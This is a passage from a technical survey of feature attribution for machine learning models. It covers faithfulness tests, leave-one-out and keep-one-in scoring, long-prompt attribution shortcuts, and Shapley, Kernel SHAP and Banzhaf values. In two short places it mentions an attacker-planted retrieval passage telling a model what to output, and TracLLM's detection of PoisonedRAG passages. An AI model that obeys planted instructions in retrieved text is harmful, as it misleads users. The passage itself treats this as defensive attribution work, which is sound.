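- **Other tests.** Beam search needed to remove the fewest words to change the predicted label, 25.2 percent compared with 28.1 for LIME. Removing just its top word changed the label in 25.0 percent of reviews, slightly less often than for leave-one-out (26.4) and LIME (25.5).
- **Noisy rankings.** They added random noise to the rank of each word. The comprehensiveness of beam search fell slightly faster than that of other methods but remained the highest, even when the noise had changed the order of many words.
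- **Planted evidence.** They randomized the labels of the reviews, inserted words or sentences that revealed the new labels, and trained new models on the result. A model could then do well only by using the inserted text.

The planted-evidence check seems the most informative, because the search has no access to the correct answer. Beam search, LIME and leave-one-out all identified single inserted words perfectly. When only one class received an inserted sentence, 92 percent of beam search's top-ranked words came from that sentence, compared with 84 percent for LIME. When both classes received one, beam search fell to 67 percent, behind gradient saliency at 70 percent and LIME and leave-one-out, both at 72 percent. Zhou and Shah explain that deleting a sentence does not turn the review into an example of the other class, so the faithfulness scores reward something different from what this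 check measures.

Optimized attributions therefore contain real information about the model, but their lead on the target scores exaggerates their advantage. The other tests and the noise experiment also delete words from the same classifier's inputs, so any problems caused by unfamiliar inputs affect them too. Counterfactual training greatly reduced the best comprehensiveness that Hase and colleagues could find on BoolQ, and it might also reduce the beam search scores.

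Zhou and Shah would rather judge explanations by whether they help people with practical tasks. That would avoid the circularity, but Jacovi and Goldberg's example of highlighted commas shows that an explanation can be useful without being faithful.

### Rescaling scores to compare models

The same kind of search can find the worst ranking as well as the best, which makes it possible to interpret a score from an unfamiliar model. Edin and colleagues compute

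normalized AOPC = (score − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

where the limits are the lowest and highest AOPC that any ranking can reach for that model and input. Because they define sufficiency by hiding the lowest-ranked features first, the same two limits apply to both scores. The best possible sufficiency is the lower limit, and the best possible comprehensiveness is the upper one.

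Two of their toy models show how much the limits can matter. Both take four inputs, all equal to 1:

OR model: 0.7·(x₁ or x₂) + 0.3·(x₃ or x₄)

AND model: 0.7·(x₁ and x₂) + 0.3·(x₃ and x₄)

In the OR model, hiding one input of a pair changes nothing, as with A and B, whereas in the AND model it removes the pair's whole contribution. Comprehensiveness can range from 0.325 to 0.6 for the OR model and from 0.65 to 0.925 for the AND model, so the AND model's worst possible ranking scores higher than the OR model's best. The AND model's ranking would therefore seem more faithful on raw scores, but after rescaling it scores 0 and the OR model's ranking scores 1.

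Edin and colleagues found the same kind of change with real classifiers. They measured the correlation between the models' rankings before and after rescaling, where 1 means the order stayed the same. The correlation was 0.25 for comprehensiveness on AG News, a dataset of news articles, and 0.43 for sufficiency on film reviews. They list eleven studies in leading venues that compared raw scores across models, including Hase and colleagues' work on counterfactual training. A raw score may fall after such training because the limits moved, even if the attribution is no less faithful.

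Crothers and colleagues describe an earlier paper that found lower faithfulness scores for RoBERTa than for BERT and suggested that RoBERTa may be less interpretable. They measured fidelity, which is higher when fewer words must be masked to change the label. On the Wikipedia comments, BERT scored 30.4 and RoBERTa 11.8, although their classification accuracy was almost equal. On tweets about climate change, RoBERTa scored higher, at 72.2 compared with 67.8 for BERT. Crothers and colleagues conclude that such scores can be used to compare explanations of one model but not the interpretability of different models.

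Models can still score differently after rescaling. Edin and colleagues tested DecompX, an attribution method that uses all the components and layers of the network. On long Yelp reviews, its rescaled comprehensiveness was 0.75 for a BERT model trained on film reviews and 0.44 for the corresponding RoBERTa model. They suspect that the simplifying assumptions behind attribution methods do not hold for RoBERTa, but have not tested this. Another possibility is that RoBERTa responds differently to mask tokens. Rescaling cannot correct for unfamiliar masked inputs, because the limits it uses also come from masked inputs.

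The main drawback is the computation needed for the search, which takes on the order of B·N² model runs for N features and a beam size of B. For BERT, searching a text of 100 features with a beam size of 5 took about a minute on a data-center graphics processor. That beam size was enough for most datasets, but AG News needed 1,000. Edin and colleagues speculate that some features in AG News have a visible effect only when removed together, which is also why a beam of size 1 fails in the three-feature model.

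### Disagreement between tests

Chan and colleagues compared six tests in their experiment with random scores. For each test, the table shows the share of pairs in which the established method scored better and the average number of model runs required.

| Test | What it measures | BERT (%) | Convolutional network (%) | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Confidence lost when the top words are hidden | 76.7 | 75.5 | 5 |
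| Sufficiency | Confidence lost when only the top words are kept | 73.6 | 75.1 | 5 |
| Monotonicity | Whether confidence rises as words are added, least important first | 73.3 | 74.9 | 87.1 |
| Fraction of tokens | Share of words removed before the label changes | 67.6 | 64.0 | 39.4 |
| Correlation | Whether words with higher scores cause larger drops when hidden alone | 66.9 | 71.0 | 87.1 |
| Most informative token | Whether removing the top word changes the label | 8.1 | 10.5 | 1 |

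The last test does badly because removing one word rarely changes the label, so most comparisons end in a tie. Both tests based on label changes also depend on which class the model assigns to an empty text. If that is the same class as the original text, the label may never change, however good the ranking is. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency because they give the best or nearly the best results and need few model runs.

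This comparison only shows how well a test separates established methods from random scores, not whether it puts two good methods in the right order. Some disagreements also arise because the tests measure different things. Suppose the three-feature model changes its label when the output falls below 0.5. Hiding features in the order A, B, C then changes the label after two features, while the other two rankings take three. A, B, C therefore scores best on the label test, as it does on comprehensiveness, whereas A, C, B scores best on sufficiency. The same conflict could explain why LIME came first on one test and last on the other for the cop-story review.

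*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* describes a selection of words as a claim that those words contain enough of the information the model used. Sufficiency tests that claim, so it is the right test for someone who wants a short set of words that supports the prediction, while comprehensiveness is the right test for someone who wants to find all the evidence behind it.

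A test can also be faulty. When Zhou and Shah applied a version of monotonicity, random attribution scores ranked highest, with a correlation of 0.599. A good ranking puts words that contradict the prediction last, but this test adds those words first. Confidence then falls before it rises, which lowers the ranking's score. Chan and colleagues correlate confidence with the attribution scores instead of the order of the words, which may be why established methods usually beat random scores in their version.

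### Hiding features in proportion to their scores

Most of these tests use only the order of the features. If two methods rank "like" and "movie" as the top two words, comprehensiveness at that cut-off is the same for both, even if one gives "like" nearly all the importance and the other splits it equally. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) proposed soft versions of the two scores that account for the size of each attribution.

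The soft scores need no cut-off because they hide part of every token, setting some of the numbers in its vector to zero at random. If the token's attribution score is a, between 0 and 1, soft sufficiency keeps each number with probability a. Soft comprehensiveness keeps it with probability 1 − a, so important tokens lose the most.

Zhao and Aletras repeated the comparison with random scores on four datasets. The established method beat random scores in 52.9 percent of cases on soft comprehensiveness and 39.4 percent on the ordinary version. For sufficiency, the figures were 46.2 and 34.9 percent. The soft versions did better than the ordinary ones in 16 of 18 comparisons, but a coin toss would reach 50 percent, and the ordinary versions did far worse here than in Chan and colleagues' experiment. One reason may be that Zhao and Aletras treat any rise in confidence as zero change, which can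 create ties, and ties don't count as wins for the established method.

The choice of test also changed which method looked best. DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input, beat random scores more often than any other method under soft comprehensiveness. Under ordinary comprehensiveness, it ranked fourth of five.

An attribution can do very well on both soft scores without distinguishing any feature from another, because the attribution itself determines how much of the input each test hides. If a method gives every feature a score of 1, the soft sufficiency test keeps the whole input, so the model's confidence does not fall. The soft comprehensiveness test then hides the whole input, and confidence falls a lot.

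*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) reports a milder form of this problem in practice. The paper applies a version of the soft scores that hides whole tokens to Llama, an openly available language model, on film reviews. Random attribution scores kept 80 words on average, while six existing methods kept between 8 and 21. Random scores also had better soft sufficiency, at 0.132 compared with at most 0.089 for the six methods.

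Their correction makes every method keep the same expected share of words, π. It raises all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that their average equals π:

(1/m) · Σ sᵢ^α = π

Here m is the number of words and sᵢ is the score of word i. For example, one method might score three words 0.81, 0.49 and 0.25, and another might score them 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. Both rank the words in the same order, but the first would keep 52 percent of the words on average and the second 70 percent. With π = 0.7, the correction takes the square root of the first method's scores and leaves the second method's unchanged, so both get the same result. If all the scores are equal, the corrected test hides words at random, which closes the loophole.

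Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and measure the area under the resulting curve. In their example on short film reviews, most methods beat random scores on soft sufficiency only when the test kept about half to two thirds of the words. They could not tell whether the model needed more context or the methods had put the top words in the wrong order. They acknowledge that the altered vectors may still differ from those of natural text, so controlling how much text is hidden does not solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs.

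Researchers now use both kinds of score. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a study of hate speech detection, reports ordinary scores for explanations that select a set of words and soft scores for explanations that give each word a weight.

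## Leave-one-out and keep-one-in

Leave-one-out and keep-one-in are the simplest masking methods, because each changes one feature at a time. Leave-one-out starts from the full input and keep-one-in from the empty one. For feature i:

leave-one-out = v(N) − v(N without i)

keep-one-in = v(i) − v(none)

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, score a feature by v(i) alone, without subtracting v(none), and call this score single text contribution. The ranking is the same either way, because v(none) is the same for every feature, but subtracting it puts keep-one-in and leave-one-out on a common scale.

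The leave-one-out algorithm is short:

1. Run the model on the full input and record v(N).
2. Hide one feature, run the model again, and subtract the new output from v(N).
3. Restore the feature and repeat step 2 for the next one.

Leave-one-out needs n + 1 runs for an input with n features, or 16 for the 15-object scenes that Ying and colleagues used. Keep-one-in needs the same number, with the empty input in place of the full one. The runs don't depend on each other, so they can run in parallel, and scoring a single feature takes only two. Neither method samples masks, so repeating the computation gives the same scores unless the replacement function is random.

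### Covering images and erasing words

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether an image classifier located the object in a photograph or relied on its surroundings. They moved a gray square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the classifier's top prediction changed to "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest activity in the network's fifth layer came from text on the car, but the prediction was most sensitive to the wheel.

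Each position of the square needs its own run. Fleuret, in *Visualizing the processing in the input*, notes that there would ideally be as many positions as pixels, which means 50,176 runs for Zeiler and Fergus's images of 224 by 224 pixels. Moving the square in larger steps takes fewer runs but gives a coarser map. Zhou and colleagues (2014) later filled the square with random pixel values, according to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016). The scores can then change from one computation to the next.

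Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied the same idea to language. They erased single words, single entries of word vectors and single units inside the network. Their score is the relative change in the model's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label. Because they used the correct label, a negative score identifies a word that misleads the model. The lowest score they list, −0.90, belongs to "revelatory" in the negative review "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams". When the model is confident in the correct label, the original loss is close to zero, so dividing by it can turn a small change into a huge score. This may partly explain why "masterpiece" scored 104 in one of their networks and 3.3 in another.

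### Substitutes and partners

In the three-feature model f, A and B are substitutes, because either one is enough. A small change makes them partners that only work together:

g = 0.1 + 0.6·a·b + 0.2·c

| Model | Method | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| f | Keep-one-in | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| g | Leave-one-out | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| g | Keep-one-in | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

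Leave-one-out ranks C first in f, where A and B are redundant, and keep-one-in ranks C first in g, where neither A nor B has any effect alone. Each method ranks the features sensibly in the model where the other fails. In both models the output rises by 0.8 from the empty input to the full one, but none of the four sets of scores sums to 0.8.

Wang and colleagues give realistic examples of both failures. In the leave-one-out example, the question is when the second season of the series Andor comes out. One passage gives the date, April 22, 2025, and another, planted by an attacker, contains an instruction to output the same date. Removing either passage alone hardly changes the answer, so leave-one-out gives the attacker's text a low score. In the keep-one-in example, the question is whether Alice or Charlie is taller. One passage says that Alice is taller than Bob and another that Bob is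 taller than Charlie, so neither supports the answer on its own.

Leave-one-out scores can all be zero when there are perfect substitutes. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example in which three AI agents produce the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Removing any one agent leaves the team with 14 points, so each agent scores 14 − 14 = 0. This is one reason the paper's standard evaluation excludes highly redundant workflows.

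A score of zero is harmful when someone reads it as evidence of something else. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a rule that uses leave-one-out to separate what a model took from its prompt from what it already knew. The rule sets negative scores to zero and computes each passage's share of the total. Passages with a share of at least 1/k, where k is the number of passages in the prompt, count as sources, and the rule attributes the others to knowledge in the model's weights. If two passages state the same fact, removing either one may change nothing, and the rule would then wrongly attribute the fact to the weights. But if the model does already know the answer, it gives that answer with or without the passage, and both leave-one-out and keep-one-in correctly show that the passage made little difference.

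Redundant information in the data lowers a feature's leave-one-out score only if the trained model already uses that information. Li and colleagues tested networks that used GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, and found that entry 31 of the vectors dominated the scores on almost all their tasks. When they removed it and retrained the networks, entry 26 became dominant. When they removed both and retrained, performance did not drop. The other entries contained enough information for the tasks, but the original networks depended on entry 31 and could not use the others in its place without retraining.

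Computing both scores takes 2n + 2 runs and can reveal some of these cases. A feature with a high keep-one-in score and a low leave-one-out score probably has a substitute, and one with the opposite pattern probably needs another feature to have an effect. But both scores can miss a feature. Suppose a model outputs 0.9 when at least two of three features are present and 0.1 otherwise. Hiding one feature leaves the output at 0.9, and keeping only one gives 0.1, the same as hiding all three, so every feature scores zero on both methods.

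### Nearly full and nearly empty inputs

Leave-one-out hides one word of a nine-word review, while keep-one-in hides eight. On a 100-token text, leave-one-out hides 1 percent of the tokens and keep-one-in hides 99 percent. If a model has not been trained on masked inputs, the leave-one-out inputs are much closer to the text it was trained on.

Madsen and colleagues note that models such as BERT are usually pretrained with 12 or 15 percent of tokens masked. Leave-one-out masks less than 15 percent of any text of at least seven tokens, whereas keep-one-in masks far more, leaving only one token. In Crothers and colleagues' film phrase, for example, the classifier had high confidence when only "words" remained. That confidence is v(i) for "words", but it reflects the classifier's response to a row of unknown tokens more than its response to the word.

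Leave-one-out can be unreliable even though its inputs stay close to the original, because fine-tuning a model for a specific task can make it lose its ability to handle the mask token. Madsen and colleagues therefore consider leave-one-out and keep-one-in valid only after masked fine-tuning. Hase and colleagues' counterfactual training suits keep-one-in better than leave-one-out, because it hides at least half the tokens in each masked text.

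Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid blanks altogether. They compare the probability of a model's response given the full prompt with its average probability over every token that could stand in the position of interest. Each candidate's weight in the average depends on how well it fits the text before and after it, according to the same model:

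score of token i = log [P(response | prompt) / P(response | prompt with token i unknown)]

The average requires a run for every token in the model's vocabulary, usually tens of thousands. It also creates a new form of the redundancy problem. If the rest of the prompt makes a token easy to guess, the average gives most of its weight to that same token, so the score is close to zero even if the model relies on it. Shilpika and colleagues found that tokens with scores near zero were mostly predictable from their context. They tested eight models with at most 1.7 billion parameters on seven prompts, too few to establish how faithful the scores are in general.

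### Hiding groups and scoring again

Hiding A and B together lowers the output of f by 0.6, so testing groups can reveal substitutes. But choosing the groups is difficult. A prompt with 200 passages has 19,900 pairs, and there may be more than two substitutes. Hiding a whole sentence or paragraph at a time takes fewer model runs, but only helps when the substitutes are in the same sentence or paragraph. Li and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning, which improves a strategy by trial and error, to look for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the predicted label.

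TracLLM searches for the K most important passages in a long prompt:

1. Divide the passages into 2K groups.
2. Score each group with an attribution method and keep the best K.
3. Split each remaining group in half.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every group contains a single passage.

With 200 passages and K = 5, this takes at most 60 group scores instead of 200 individual ones. But if the scores come from leave-one-out, the search can discard both passages in a pair of substitutes when they are in different groups. TracLLM also runs several attribution methods and gives each passage the highest of its scores. Taking the higher of the leave-one-out and keep-one-in scores gives A, B and C scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2 in both f and g, but the features in the two-out-of-three model would still score zero. Wang and colleagues report that, on one question-answering dataset, the complete system identified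 89 percent of the malicious passages planted by PoisonedRAG, an attack on models that answer questions from retrieved documents.

Another remedy is to hide the top-ranked feature, score the remaining ones again, and repeat. In the two-out-of-three model, hiding any one feature raises the leave-one-out scores of the other two from 0 to 0.8. In f, hiding A raises B's score from 0 to 0.6, but A gets no credit before it is hidden, so the ranking is still C, A, B. The reverse procedure for keep-one-in keeps the best feature, then repeatedly adds whichever feature raises the output most. In f, this gives A, C, B, the ranking with the best sufficiency.

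Rescoring the remaining tokens after every removal takes about 5,050 runs for 100 tokens, compared with 101 for ordinary leave-one-out. Madsen and colleagues rescore in their faithfulness test because redundant tokens would otherwise distort the result. They can hide 10 percent of the tokens at a time, which reduces the total to about 550 runs. In later rounds most of the input is hidden, so the method loses the advantage of staying close to the original text.

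Shapley values average a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), on removing unhelpful passages from prompts, found leave-one-out reasonable when computation is limited, but not the best choice for accuracy and robustness.

### Leave-one-out for long prompts

When a prompt contains many documents, running a large model once per passage can cost far more than generating the answer. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, developed several shortcuts. They fix the model's original response R to a question Q with context C, and score passage s by how much its removal lowers the logarithm of the response's probability:

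log P(R | Q, C) − log P(R | Q, C without s)

They tested the shortcuts on a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. The correlations below come from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require information from several Wikipedia articles.

| Shortcut | How it works | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Caching | Reuse the computations for the text before the removed passage | About 1.6 times faster, with nearly identical scores |
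| Grouping | Score paragraphs, then only the sentences in the best ones | Paragraph scores had a correlation of 0.97 with the sums of their sentence scores |
| Smaller model | Compute the scores with a smaller model from the same family | Correlation of 0.94 for 8 billion parameters and 0.88 for 1 billion |
| Preselection | Let a smaller model choose passages for the large one to score | The 8-billion model's top ten included 85 percent of the passages with unusually high scores |

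Caching works because these models process text from left to right, so removing a passage affects only the computations after it. In theory, caching saves about half the work. Combining shortcuts made computing the scores more than 300 times faster, and about 30 times faster than generating the response. At that speed, the scores' agreement with the sentences people had marked as important fell by only 10 percent.

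Liu and colleagues measured how well the shortcuts reproduce exact leave-one-out scores, which miss substitutes, so even a perfect approximation would miss them too. The correlation of 0.97 also depends on the data. If A and B were two sentences in one paragraph, the paragraph would score 0.6 while its sentence scores added up to 0. The high correlation suggests that such paragraphs were uncommon in HotpotQA, but they may be common in documents that repeat their main points.

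Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, developed an algorithm whose number of model evaluations does not grow with the length of a long prompt. They give each token a weight from 0 (kept) to 1 (hidden) and partly mask the attention it receives, so the output φ becomes a smooth function of the weights. The output with only token i hidden is then a Taylor series around the full prompt:

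φ(only i hidden) = φ(nothing hidden) + T₁(i) + T₂(i) + T₃(i) + …

One forward and one backward pass give the output on the full prompt and T₁ for every token. To estimate the later terms, the algorithm measures how the gradient changes when the weights move in random directions, and each direction yields an estimate for all tokens at once. It then hides the tokens with the least certain estimates one at a time and computes their scores exactly.

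The guarantee requires the model to be "stable", meaning that the terms of the series shrink quickly as their degree rises. The algorithm then keeps every error proportional to ε, with 99 percent probability, using a number of evaluations proportional to √log(1/ε)/ε. For ε = 0.01 that expression is about 215, regardless of the prompt's length, but the actual number also depends on a constant factor, and each evaluation takes more work than an ordinary run. Liaw and colleagues prove that, apart from the constant, no algorithm with the same kind of access to the model can do better. In their test on a small retrieval task with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the terms shrank as the assumption requires. Stability also depends on how one implements partial hiding. Because the directions are random, the scores vary somewhat between computations, unlike those of exact leave-one-out.

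## Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value covers the two extremes tested by leave-one-out and keep-one-in, as well as every combination of features in between. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in game theory in 1953 as a fair way to divide a group's profit among its members. To apply it to a model, we treat the features as the group's members and v(S) as the profit that the set S earns.

Suppose all features start out hidden and return one at a time, in random order. Each feature gets credit for the change in the output when it returns, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. The three-feature model f = 0.1 + 0.6·min(1, a + b) + 0.2·c has six orders:

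| Order | Credit for A | Credit for B | Credit for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| A, C, B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Unlike the leave-one-out and keep-one-in scores, the averages sum to 0.8, which is v(N) − v(none). In the two-out-of-three model, where those methods gave every feature zero, a feature raises v by 0.8 whenever it is added second, so each Shapley value is 0.8/3, or about 0.27.

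Many orders place the same features before feature i, so we can group them by the set S that comes first:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For A, the fraction is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for B alone, 1/6 for C alone, and 1/3 for B and C together. A adds 0.6 to the empty set and to C alone, and nothing to the other two sets, so the weighted sum is again 0.3.

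The sets of each size have a combined weight of 1/n in the Shapley value. Keep-one-in uses the smallest set and leave-one-out uses the largest, so each has a weight of 1/n. With 100 features, each has 1 percent of the weight, and the other 98 percent goes to partly masked inputs. A model that responds erratically to such inputs will have erratic Shapley values.

The average also discards information. In g = 0.1 + 0.6·a·b + 0.2·c, adding A raises the output by 0.6 only if B is already present, and vice versa. Each comes after the other in half of the orders, so the scores for A, B and C are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, the same as in f. Shapley values therefore can't distinguish f from g, although comparing leave-one-out with keep-one-in can.

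### The axioms

The usual argument for Shapley values is that no other method has all of these properties:

- **Efficiency:** the scores sum to v(N) − v(none).
- **Symmetry:** two features with the same effect in every context get the same score.
- **Dummy:** a feature that never changes the output gets zero.
- **Linearity:** the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their scores.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, a family of methods for estimating Shapley values, and justified it with a different list of requirements. They require efficiency, a score of zero for absent features, and consistency, meaning that if a model changes so that a feature's effect rises or stays the same in every context, its score must not fall. They claimed that these requirements imply symmetry. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The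 Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give a counterexample that uses one fixed order of features instead of averaging over all orders. In f, the fixed order A, B, C would give scores of 0.6, 0 and 0.2. This method meets all three of Lundberg and Lee's requirements, and only symmetry rules it out.

### Sampling orders

Fifteen features have more than a trillion orders, so in practice people estimate Shapley values from a sample. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) credits Castro and colleagues (2009) with the general form of permutation sampling:

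1. Run the model with every feature hidden.
2. Draw a random order of the features.
3. Restore the features in that order, run the model after each one, and credit the feature with the change in output.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new orders, and average each feature's credits.

The first and last outputs are the same for every order, so each order needs n − 1 new runs. For a scene with 15 objects, 100 orders take 1,402 runs, including the two shared ones.

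The credits within one order always sum to v(N) − v(none), because all outputs except the first and last cancel. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that if a model's features fall into groups with separate, additive effects, every order also gives the exact total for each group. In f, every order gives C exactly 0.2, and A and B together exactly 0.6. Only the division between A and B depends on the sample, so a correct total is no evidence that the individual scores are accurate. For example, if A comes before B in seven of ten sampled orders, the estimates are 0.42 for A and 0.18 for B.

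Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied sampling to model explanation. As Lundberg and Lee describe it, their method estimates each feature's score separately and fills in hidden features with values from training examples, so each sampled difference needs two model runs, one with the feature and one without it. Restoring the features of a 15-object scene one at a time instead gives 15 differences from 16 runs.

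### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP obtains all the scores at once from a regression. Like LIME, it approximates the model's output on masked inputs by adding up one number per kept feature:

v(S) ≈ v(none) + Σ φᵢ, summed over the features i in S

The fit depends on how much weight each mask receives. LIME's weights are a rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee showed that the solution equals the Shapley values when a mask that keeps k of n features has the weight

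w(k) = (n − 1) / [C(n, k) · k · (n − k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of masks that keep k features. The weight is infinite for the empty mask and the full mask. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains that the algorithm handles these two as exact constraints, so the approximation must match v(none) and v(N). The procedure, in the form that Covert and Lee (2020) analyze in *Improving KernelSHAP*, is:

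1. Run the model on the full input and on the empty one.
2. Draw random masks between these extremes, with probabilities proportional to w(k).
3. Run the model on each masked input.
4. Find the scores φᵢ with the smallest average squared error, subject to the constraint that they sum to v(N) − v(none).

The regression in step 4 treats all drawn masks equally because the weights already determine how likely each mask is to be drawn in step 2, and applying them again would count them twice. If every mask is instead drawn with the same probability, the regression has to include the weights.

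For 15 features, the weights favor masks that keep or hide almost everything:

| Features kept | Masks of each size | Weight of one mask | Share of draws for each size (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 14 | 15 | 0.067 | 16.5 |
| 2 or 13 | 105 | 0.0051 | 8.9 |
| 4 or 11 | 1,365 | 0.00023 | 5.2 |
| 7 or 8 | 6,435 | 0.000039 | 4.1 |

A third of the draws keep only one feature or hide only one. Each mask of intermediate size is unlikely to be drawn, but there are so many of them that together they make up much of the sample.

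Step 4 has an explicit solution. Write each mask as a column z of ones and zeros, let M be the average of z·zᵀ over the drawn masks, and let b be the average of z·[v(z) − v(none)]. Without the constraint, the best scores are M⁻¹b. If they exceed the required total by e, the constrained solution is

φ = M⁻¹b − e · M⁻¹1 / (1ᵀM⁻¹1)

where 1 is a column of ones. The three-feature model f has six masks between the extremes, all with the same weight. Regression without the constraint gives A, B and C scores of 0.42, 0.42 and 0.32. These sum to 1.16, which is 0.36 too much. The correction subtracts 0.12 from each, leaving 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. The constraint is therefore part of what makes the result a Shapley value.

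Covert and Lee prove that the estimates converge to the Shapley values as the number of masks grows. They could not prove that the estimates are right on average for a limited number of masks, but in their experiments nearly all of the error came from random variation between runs rather than bias.

### Average effect and the Banzhaf value

Average effect needs no regression. It scores a feature by the mean output over masks that keep it minus the mean output over masks that hide it. If the masks keep each feature independently with a probability of one half, every combination of the other features is equally likely, so with enough samples the score approaches

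βᵢ = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) · Σ [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The Banzhaf value, another measure from game theory, averages the same differences as the Shapley value but weights every set equally. Liu, Witter and colleagues (2024) note in *Kernel Banzhaf* that many people find this more intuitive for machine learning.

Ying and colleagues state that average effect gives the same result as Kernel SHAP when the number of samples is large, provided the masks treat each feature independently. This holds for f and g, whose Banzhaf values are also 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. It fails for a model that outputs 1 when all three of its features are present and 0 otherwise. Adding a feature to that model changes the output only if the other two are already present. Independent masks keep both of the others a quarter of the time, so each feature's Banzhaf value is 1/4. In a random order, a feature comes last a third of the time, so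 its Shapley value is 1/3. The Banzhaf values sum to 3/4, although the output rises by 1. With ten features that only work together, each feature's Banzhaf value is 1/512 and its Shapley value is 1/10.

The two values always agree when features interact only in pairs, and can differ when three or more interact. More samples do not remove the difference, because the two methods converge to different numbers. Changing the probability p of keeping a feature does not remove it in general either. In the three-feature case the score is p², which equals the Shapley value of 1/3 at p ≈ 0.58. But at that p, two features that only work together each score 0.58, while their Shapley value is 1/2.

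Averaging over all values of p does work. *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified O(n²) Computation of Shapley Vectors* (2025) attributes the underlying result to Owen. The procedure is to draw p uniformly between 0 and 1, keep each of the other features with probability p, and compare the outputs with and without feature i. In the three-feature case, the average of p² is 1/3.

The claim may come from a different regression. Liu, Witter and colleagues prove that an unweighted regression over all masks, with +½ for a kept feature and −½ for a hidden one, has the Banzhaf values as its exact solution. Average effect would agree with that regression, but Ying and colleagues use the Shapley weights. Their main definition also omits the constraint on the total, which they say their formula "can" satisfy, so their Kernel SHAP scores may not be Shapley values. In their results with 1,000 samples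 per explanation, the two methods had almost the same sufficiency on computer-generated scenes (17.06 and 17.35) but very different sufficiency on VQA-HAT, a dataset of questions about photographs (36.12 for Kernel SHAP and 7.51 for average effect). These figures don't separate sampling noise from other causes of the difference.

### Many Shapley values for one prediction

The uniqueness argument applies only after someone has chosen v(S). Sundararajan and Najmi compare three ways to fill in the hidden features:

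- **Conditional:** average the output over data points that agree with the input on the kept features.
- **Baseline:** take the hidden values from one fixed baseline input.
- **Random baseline:** draw baseline inputs from the data, and average the results.

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with the conditional version. Kernel SHAP usually treats features as independent, so it uses the random-baseline version, which fills in hidden values without regard to the kept ones.

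The conditional version can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. In an example by Sundararajan and Najmi, the model outputs y² and never uses x. Nearly all data points are (1, 1) or (1, 2), in equal numbers, so the average output is about 2.5. The point to explain is a rare one, (5, 5), where the output is 25. Knowing that x is 5 identifies this point, so the expected output given x alone is 25, and the same is true given y alone. The two features split the difference of about 22.5 equally, so x gets about 11.25, whereas it would get zero with a fixed baseline.

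They found the same problem in a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten features. The conditional version gave nonzero scores to the other seven. When they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, so that no two patients shared a value, all ten features received identical scores because any one of them was then enough to identify the patient.

Even the sum of the scores depends on the choice. Suppose two features are always both 0 or both 1, equally often, and the model outputs their product. Its average output is 0.5 on the real data but 0.25 if we draw the features separately. For an input where both are 1, the scores therefore sum to 0.5 in the first case and 0.75 in the second.

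Sundararajan and Najmi favor the baseline version and prove it is the only method that satisfies a longer list of axioms, stated in terms of the model itself. Hiding words with a mask token or objects with a fixed vector is a baseline method. The user still has to choose the baseline, and the axioms do not determine which one is right.

Counterfactual training makes the distinction less sharp. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, explain that a classifier trained on randomly masked images learns to estimate each class's probability given the visible patches. Hiding patches from such a model therefore approximates the conditional version, even though a fixed value replaces them. Credit for a correlated feature is then less misleading, because the model has learned to use that feature when more direct evidence is missing.

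### Why the axioms do not guarantee a good test score

None of the axioms concerns sufficiency or comprehensiveness. A Shapley value averages over every set of the other features, while the test masks only a few sets, all determined by the ranking. For a 15-object scene, Ying and colleagues' three cut-offs use six of the 32,768 possible masked inputs.

Since f and g have the same Shapley values, they also have the same Shapley ranking: A and B tied at the top, then C. The test scores depend on the model, however. Averaged over the top feature and the top two, as before, they are:

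| Ranking | Comprehensiveness in f | Sufficiency in f | Comprehensiveness in g | Sufficiency in g |
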